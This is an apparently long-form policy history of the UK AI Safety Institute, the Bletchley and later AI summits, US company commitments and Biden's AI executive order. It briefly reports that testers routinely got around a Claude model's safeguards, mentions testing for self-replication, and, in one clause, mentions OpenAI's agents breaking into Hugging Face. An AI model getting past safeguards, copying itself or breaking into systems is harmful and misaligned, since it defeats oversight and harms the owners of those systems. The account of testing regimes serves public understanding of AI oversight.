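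This was a reasonable deal for a government with little leverage. It had just told business that it would not legislate for the time being, and most of the companies were American. But officials would struggle to check the promise about logs, and they could not study a model's internal workings through a chat interface. The *First progress report* nevertheless said in September that the companies had promised "deep model access". When TIME interviewed Hogarth for its profile that summer, he would not say what kind of access, if any, the government had.

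At Bletchley, nine companies agreed that governments could test their next models before and after release. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In joint tests of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The UK institute often did not disclose its findings or whether companies had acted on them. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

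### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth knew the industry because he had invested in it. The UK government announced in June 2023 that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The announcement did not name the companies, but the government later disclosed four that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic was one of the three companies that had promised access to their models.

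Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023, alongside Stability AI's head of public policy (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023). When asked about conflicts of interest, he said he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions". Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, wrote to the department for more detail.

Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, replied on 19 October that officials had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings and were "putting in place" a suitable measure for each. The government had said in June that the measures would apply from the start of his role, but some were apparently still unfinished four months later. Munby also declined to publish the agreement Hogarth had signed, saying it was commercially sensitive, so nobody outside the department could judge whether he had sold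 enough of his holdings, or sold them soon enough.

That month The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation by a campaign group, described the taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to the effective altruists among its members. The first complaint was fair in that the taskforce and the industry were closely connected. Clifford declared to the UK government that he held shares in many technology companies and had a relative who worked at GovAI and had been seconded to the technology department. But nearly everyone with years of experience in frontier AI had gained it at the companies or at nonprofits that shared donors with them, and a taskforce without such people could not have tested anything. Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, the most serious problem in Hogarth's case, but it does not remove friendships or a shared view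 of what matters. The government could have answered more of the criticism by publishing the agreement immediately.

### After Sunak

At the end of the summit, the government put the taskforce "on a permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute kept the taskforce's chair and most of its methods, but it had no legal power to make companies cooperate. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024) gives the institute's funding as £400 million to the end of the decade. It summarises a report in which Stowell's committee criticised the government for focusing disproportionately on safety and warned that the UK would miss opportunities (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*).

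The institute lost its main political supporter when Sunak was defeated in the general election of July 2024, but Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Those rules might have given the institute legal rights of access, but no bill had reached Parliament by January 2025.

Clifford also advised the new Labour government, which asked him for a plan to exploit AI's opportunities, published it in January 2025, and made him the prime minister's AI adviser until that summer. His successor was Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who would divide the week between the institute and Downing Street, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Her appointment gave the institute direct access to the prime minister,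 which it might have lost when Sunak left office.

In February 2025 the government renamed the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute, reportedly to fit the approach of Donald Trump's White House, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Security was already part of its work. Security officials had sat on the advisory board from the start, and Hogarth had given priority to cyberattacks and pathogens in 2023. This made the change easier than it would have been for an organisation devoted mainly to discrimination or superintelligence.

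Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the third since the taskforce began. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) treat the institute as one of the country's main assets in dealing with the US and China, and report that it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. Their view of the institute may be sympathetic, since Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, which had helped to staff the technology department in 2023, but the early access is a matter of fact.

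The institute probably lasted because it was useful to governments with different aims and threatened nobody. Hassabis, Altman and Yann LeCun all praised it in its first months, and LeCun hoped it would bring hard data to a field full of "wild speculations". They might have been less supportive if the institute had been able to block the release of a model.

Two of the people behind the taskforce later went to work for Anthropic, one of the companies it tests. Sunak became a paid senior adviser in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. ACOBA found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and barred him from lobbying the UK government for two years after he left office. Anthropic hired Clifford in 2026. On 7 September he resigned as chair of ARIA after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford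 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

These later jobs make it harder for the public to trust an arrangement that depends on goodwill between officials and companies, though they are not evidence that either man favoured Anthropic in 2023. In a letter to the government, the House of Commons raises Clifford's move alongside the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and asks whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still enough or whether ministers are considering a law.

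## Matt Clifford, Jonathan Black and the Bletchley Park summit

When Rishi Sunak announced an AI summit on 7 June 2023, he had no firm date, guest list or text to sign. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped design the UK's AI taskforce, and Jonathan Black, an experienced diplomat, led the preparations. Less than five months later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the US and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day, a smaller group of governments and nine companies backed government testing of new models.

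### From Washington to a negotiating team

Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington, the day before he met President Biden. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He got neither. The official announcement, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised only that the summit would discuss the risks and how countries could reduce them together. It cited the previous week's statement on extinction and carried endorsements from Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

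Two months later, on 10 August, the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed what was still unsettled: the date, the invitations, the intended result, China's participation and who in the government was in charge. The government named Clifford and Black as the prime minister's representatives the same day.

Black had been a deputy national security adviser and the UK's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit. Clifford knew the AI companies but had never done a job like this. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* called him one of the only people from the private sector to hold such a diplomatic role. Clifford later told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he had arrived with a narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return. He soon found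 that technology companies also had other quarrels with the government, including one over its online safety bill, as did foreign governments, whose dealings with Britain went far beyond AI.

He spent ten weeks on the summit and another two handing over. By the end of October, British ministers or senior officials had held talks with more than 30 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). The organisers spoke to the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly, then daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign policy think tank, wrote that its staff had supported parts of the summit behind the scenes, though it cited this to argue that institutions like itself are essential to such diplomacy.

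### Why the organisers thought time was short

Six days after the summit, Clifford explained the hurry to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, alongside Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology. The committee published the transcript as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a given model could do.

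He also thought voluntary testing was about to get weaker. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when its chatbot had no serious competitor. By late 2023 it had several, and each month of testing would delay sales by a month. Testing for the worst cyber and biological threats also required secret knowledge that governments had and companies lacked.

Another reason, Clifford told ChinaTalk, was that China felt far behind in the autumn of 2023, when American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working, and so had a motive to talk. He said Chinese companies had recovered their confidence within months, and he doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have produced even the declaration.

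The forecast about models was only partly right. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was markedly better at reasoning than earlier models, but GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. The argument about China is harder to test, and Clifford made it with hindsight. It does fit the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

### The choices that shaped the meeting

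The organisers kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two priorities: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing forums such as the OECD and the G7. This avoided duplication and gave the UK a subject that no other forum had claimed. But as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* pointed out, nine of the countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. These countries were therefore outside most of the forums that were supposed to deal with the other risks.

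The agenda had broadened somewhat by the time of the meeting. The programme the UK government published in October had four roundtables on risk, covering misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and AI's effects on society, including bias and election disruption. Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk. He also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about how much else "safety" should cover.

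Clifford wrote that the summit would have about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 came. The UK government's list of confirmed organisations included 46 from universities and civil society. Much of the network that had done the preparatory work for testing attended, including the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Some prominent critics of the industry also attended, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Half of the 40 industry bodies on the list had their headquarters in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

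The UK government and its partners held 24 events before the summit for people who were not invited, and the government described these events as a "truly inclusive public dialogue". Trade unions and campaign groups did not accept them as a substitute for attending the summit.

Inviting China was the riskiest choice, and some members of Sunak's own party opposed it. Clifford thought an international discussion of AI without China would lack credibility. In Beijing, he and his colleagues found it much easier than expected to persuade their hosts to talk. At the Beijing Academy of AI, he heard a presentation on risks that included autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4. He said the list of dangers could have come from an online forum for effective altruists. The shared vocabulary made it easier to draft a text together but did not guarantee that the two sides would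 adopt similar policies.

The organisers divided the summit to keep China in the meeting without sharing security work with it. Clifford described the result as a thin layer of agreement for the whole world and a thicker one for the West. All the countries attended the first day. On the second, Sunak chaired a session about testing with the companies and governments that had close security ties, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired another for ministers from every country, including China.

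When an MP asked whether China had refused to join the testing agreement, Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never intended to include China. He explained that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it. This reasonably described the chatbot market in 2023 but soon went out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and developers around the world were building on Chinese open models that no Bletchley government had tested before release.

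The UK government also prepared the delegates by publishing a discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a week before the summit. It reviewed the evidence for many dangers, noted that some experts thought them overstated, and concluded that more research was necessary. It described the "overarching risk" as a loss of public trust that would deny people AI's benefits, so governments keen on AI could take the paper seriously without becoming pessimists. The summit had given both ministers and companies a deadline, and two days after the paper appeared, seven leading companies published their own safety policies.

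At the roundtables on the first day, the taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations. One showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed, but thought it had helped to advance the discussion. Seeing a problem demonstrated was probably more persuasive than reading about it for a minister who could not judge a technical paper. The demonstrations also showed what a state testing team could do while the UK was asking other governments to support state testing.

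### The declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They also called the issues of bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important", in a paragraph before the one on frontier AI.

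The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop national policies to deal with them. Both plans left each government free to decide what to do. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration did not require any law, test or report. New Zealand, which was on the guest list but not among the original signatories, joined in October 2024.

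Clifford told MPs that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the negotiations began. He named three unresolved questions: whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to use, how broadly to understand safety, and what would happen to countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it. The declaration took no position on open models.

### The testing agreement

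The UK published the result of Sunak's session as a chair's statement, which nobody signed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the EU and the companies. The companies were the seven that had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, plus the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

The participants acknowledged that governments have a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models before and after release. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and, where it was safe, share the results. Until then, developers had mostly decided for themselves whether their models were safe.

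The companies promised less in this text than the organisers' accounts suggest. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for extreme risks before release. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also reported that the companies would support independent testing. But in the statement the companies only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing and accepted a responsibility to test their own models. It does not commit any company to handing over an unreleased model, allowing a minimum period for testing or delaying a release after a bad result.

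Clifford set out the sensible principle that governments should be able to test a model in every form in which the public will receive it. Testers need the chatbot if customers will use one, the ability to train the model further if customers will have it, and the whole model if the developer will publish it. This principle would have corrected one of the main faults in ARC's examination of GPT-4, but the statement did not include it.

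### What Sunak stood to gain

The summit gave Sunak a chance to show that Britain could still lead after leaving the EU. When he announced the summit, his government claimed that Brexit allowed it to act faster on AI. Ada Derana's *UK to host world’s first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described him as fighting an "often uphill battle" to show that the country still mattered.

The week before the summit, Gill suggested two other motives in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), a commentary for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office and may have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. He may also have welcomed a distraction from problems at home. But Gill thought Sunak sincerely believed the subject mattered, since it would win him few votes. That is persuasive, because a prime minister facing defeat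 had more obvious ways to try to win an election.

The summit brought Sunak good publicity and some embarrassment. Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen came, although Harris had confirmed only a week earlier. Sunak then interviewed Musk on stage, where he asked whether Musk approved of inviting China and did not challenge his prediction that work would become optional. In a second article, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill found the spectacle strange but judged that the summit had achieved its narrow aims, with results at the upper end of what had seemed plausible. He also thought voters were unlikely to notice, and Sunak lost the general election eight months later.

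Before the summit, Gill wrote that the gamble would have paid off if, in three years, the UK was at the forefront of an international scientific network setting the global agenda. The UK does help to run Bengio's international report, but the US did not endorse the latest edition, the UN has a rival panel, and other hosts have set the agenda of the later summits.

### Thin texts and the organisers' reply

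Many critics thought Bletchley had produced too little. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised a "clear lack of steps" towards regulation. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) called the progress limited but meaningful, and noted that the government had given few details about early access to models.

Clifford acknowledged that neither text was binding. He told MPs that the declaration was "not a treaty" and that the companies could in theory abandon the testing agreement the next day. He defended the agreement by saying that they had entered into it in good faith and that it continued work begun over the summer. At that time, he said, the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. A binding treaty would have taken far longer to negotiate and might well have excluded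 China or the US. If the organisers were right that new models were only months away, a weak agreement in November was more useful than a strong one years later.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and made a similar case in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He conceded that both texts contained little detail, but thought the realistic alternative was no meeting. He argued that dates and deadlines matter to bureaucracies, and that the summit had created a group of officials who would meet again. Martin had a professional connection to Black, who was a fellow at the school where Martin taught.

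He was more critical of the emphasis on extinction. He wrote that ten or twenty years earlier, governments had worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the ordinary software flaws that criminals and hostile states exploited every day. He feared that officials would repeat the mistake with AI. The comparison is a useful warning about limited staff and attention, but the failure of one predicted catastrophe to happen is weak evidence about the chance of another.

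The MPs complained mainly that the government's legislative plans, set out in the King's Speech the day before the hearing, included no AI bill. Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if powers written before modern AI needed no changes. Voluntary agreements would have been easier to defend as a first step if the UK, as host, had been preparing a second one.

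### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Clifford counted the promise of two more summits among Bletchley's main achievements, because it would keep the subject on the international agenda. When an MP asked whether they would also concentrate on safety, Clifford answered that the hosts would decide, although South Korea and France had agreed to host on that basis. He then left for Paris to brief the French negotiators. Two days later he returned to his company, before the government had decided who would lead the work after him. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* predicted that the next hosts would use the same freedom as the UK to fit the agenda to their national goals.

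| Summit | Main results | Positions of the US, China and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier risks; statement on testing | All three joined the declaration; China had no part in the testing agreement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company promises on dangerous models; statements by leaders and ministers | The US and UK signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
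| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; the US and UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits; company promises on usage data and languages | All three endorsed the declaration |

The Seoul summit stayed closest to Bletchley, partly because the UK co-hosted it. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish something like a responsible scaling policy before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within the policy's limits. This was more specific than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley, though each company chose its own limits and nobody could enforce them. By the Paris summit, most of the large American developers had published a policy, but some other signatories had not.

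France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused mainly on investment, jobs, the environment and access to the technology. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the UK, which had started the series, refused. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

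Those objections were consistent with the British position at Bletchley, where officials had cared most about security. But Keir Starmer's government also wanted good relations with President Trump, whose administration had refused to sign too. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the summit, and the new name fits either explanation. The government denied that it was following the US.

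India's AI Impact Summit was far larger than Bletchley and focused on economic development and wider access to AI. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, which was again voluntary. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises were useful to India, which has hundreds of languages, but were only loosely related to catastrophic risk.

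The UK's summary of the Bletchley summit listed more ambitious ideas for future summits to discuss, including turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. None of the three later summits adopted any of these ideas.

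## White House officials, company promises and the executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered subjects ranging from biological weapons to housing discrimination. Two days later, while delegates at Bletchley Park discussed misuse and loss of control, Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the US embassy in London that the United States would create an AI safety institute. Biden relied mainly on officials who already held senior posts, whereas Rishi Sunak had relied on investors and a doctoral student to design Britain's response. The officials had no new law to work with, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

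### The officials and the president

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, managed AI policy for the White House. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer, ran its Office of Science and Technology Policy. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what new AI systems could do, as Levy (2024) recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and the specialist of the three, served as special adviser on AI.

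Biden needed little persuading. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), he saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how software could clone a voice from a three-second recording. He thought the government had acted too late on social media and told his staff not to move "at a normal government pace". His final review of the order was scheduled for 30 minutes but took 70. Barack Obama also helped draft the policy, according to aides quoted in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

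This fits Cairney's view that entrepreneurs in a very large political system use openings they did not create. ChatGPT had already made the president want to act, and Reed turned that interest into decisions across many agencies within months. He and Prabhakar were doing their jobs and took little personal risk, so they only partly meet the strict definition of a policy entrepreneur.

Jason Matheny, the founder of the Georgetown think tank CSET, has a better claim to being a policy entrepreneur. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, before taking over RAND. While in the White House, he recruited Buchanan from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became known for his part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. So well before ChatGPT, the White House employed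 someone used to treating computing power as a resource that governments could measure and control.

The newspaper described the recruitment as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so donors did not pay for his White House work. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

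### What the companies promised about outside testing

On 4 May 2023 Harris and nine other senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The White House (2023) recorded that Biden dropped by, and that the officials raised the need for more openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and protection against attackers. Negotiations over the next eleven weeks produced eight voluntary commitments, which Amazon, Meta and Inflection also accepted on 21 July.

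The most important commitment for governments concerned "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to use both their own staff and independent experts for all major releases of the models covered. They were to pay particular attention to five subjects:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
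- finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's ability to copy itself;
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society.

The companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations, leaving out dangerous details. But they could choose the outside experts and decide how long testing lasted. They did not have to give the government a model, or delay the release of one that tested badly.

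The July commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 did not have to submit it for outside testing. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Adobe. Few of the eight were competing to build the most capable model, and under the July definition some would have promised almost nothing about testing. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) solved this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

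In *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023), Reed told CNN that the promises were a "bridge" and that outside testing would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". White House officials admitted that they could not enforce the promises and that some companies were already keeping some of them. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, where Reed now runs the work on AI, warned that technology companies often offered "a lot of lip service".

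The commitments are written to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. No such federal regulations existed by December 2026, so the companies are formally still bound by a temporary arrangement after more than three years.

Only Congress could follow the White House's interim measures with legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman joined union and civil rights leaders at the first, and Schumer reported that everyone agreed the government should have some role in regulating AI. That agreement committed the participants to little, because it didn't cover which rules to adopt or whom they would bind. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI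 research and left the drafting of laws to Senate committees, which produced no general law on AI safety.

### How the order worked in law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if Congress has already given the president the power to do so. Biden's lawyers found that power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence.

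The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still counted if it had safeguards against misuse, presumably because users can sometimes get around them.

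Dangerous abilities are hard to define before anyone has tested for them, so the order also set a temporary threshold that a company could calculate in advance. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, also had to report them. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though in practice it would take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. The government would therefore learn where companies could train such a model as well as which companies planned to.

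A developer above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. NIST, the standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had done of a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, influence events, or replicate itself.

Unlike the July commitments, these duties were binding, but they only required companies to report information. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release because of a bad test result. It also did not require outside testing, so the voluntary commitments went further on that point.

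### How much came from RAND

Both the order's legal basis and its threshold had appeared in testimony from RAND. In his 19 April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. His example of a large training run was 10^27 "bit operations". This is closer to the order's threshold than it looks, because a single operation on an ordinary number involves many bits.

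His colleague Jeff Alstott, also a former White House official, made six proposals to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Several of the proposals in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) have a counterpart in the order:

| Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Owners report large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second |
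| Developers keep models secure, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report how they protect their models |
| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results |
| Manufacturers screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen |

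Senator Ted Cruz claimed in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order "captures all six" proposals. The order covers much the same subjects but lacks the strongest proposal, an independent assessment that could delay a release. The September match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the White House was already drafting the order by July and the number could have originated on either side. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because it linked the Defense Production Act to reporting training runs before the White House had met the company heads.

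RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That does not rule out influence through public testimony or other RAND staff. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, which gave critics of the donors another reason to object.

### Catastrophe, civil rights and China in one text

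Britain kept its summit narrow by leaving discrimination and mass automation to other forums. Biden's order was broader, and security was only one of its eight guiding principles. The others included fair competition, support for workers through collective bargaining, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Agencies had to address algorithms that rejected tenants as well as models that could help terrorists.

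White House officials added catastrophic risk to an existing programme on present harms, whereas British officials built a new organisation around it. The difference was partly political. Fortune reported that labour and civil rights groups, important allies of a Democratic president, put significant pressure on the White House. The administration had also published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

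The order's provisions on China mainly concerned cloud computing. American export controls could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced chips but not necessarily from renting them in an American data centre. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. These provisions relied on emergency economic powers. They gave people worried about China a reason to support an order that also pleased the unions.

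In London, Harris argued for a broad definition of AI safety that covers the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats against individuals (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence, then asked of a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" She also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination, roughly ten times the known 2023 funding of the main nonprofits working on catastrophic risk.

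This framing gave more groups a stake in the policy but also gave opponents more to attack. In his letter, Cruz quoted Harris's definition of risk, called NIST's safety standards "woke" and presented the order as a plan to control speech. That charge would have been harder to make against a policy limited to weapons and cyberattacks, although Cruz also objected to the reporting requirements.

### The American institute and Paul Christiano

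Harris's institute, part of NIST, would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write guidance on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). It had much less money than its British counterpart, which started with £100 million. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million, and that NIST as a whole was short of staff in key technologies and worked in substandard buildings.

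Paul Christiano's expected appointment as head of AI safety caused a dispute inside NIST. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluators tested GPT-4, and had advised the British taskforce. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and complained that the Commerce Department had rushed the process. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed him the following month.

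The staff had reason to worry about their agency's reputation, since companies follow NIST's voluntary standards largely because they see NIST as neutral. But Christiano had rare experience in the work the institute had to do and, as in Britain, few comparable candidates came from outside the same circle. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many employees objected.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, which neither the July commitments nor the order had required.

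### One signature

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the revocation was one of dozens of items listed in another order, at section 2(ggg). Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The Republican platform had promised the repeal in summer 2024.

Supporters had foreseen that the order might not last. Cruz's letter quotes a RAND paper from April 2024, which warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. A president can cancel an order without a vote, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

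A finished regulation would have fallen in between, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before withdrawing one. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. The power behind the rule was also temporary, since most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, and the next deadline was then September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*.

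The officials may still have been right to use an executive order, fragile as it was. Congress was not about to pass a law in 2023, so the alternative was probably no binding duty at all.

Trump's revocation of the executive order did not abolish the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. The department also wanted it to resist foreign regulation that might burden American companies. Discrimination was no longer part of its stated mission. The British institute had changed its name in a similar way four months earlier, and both governments continued to test models for security threats. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, though the conservative America First Policy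 Institute still considered it underfunded compared with institutes abroad.

### Trump's own order

By the spring of 2026, the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had revived interest in testing models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on such testing on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. An official quoted by Lawfare said that Sacks had called without anyone's knowledge and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

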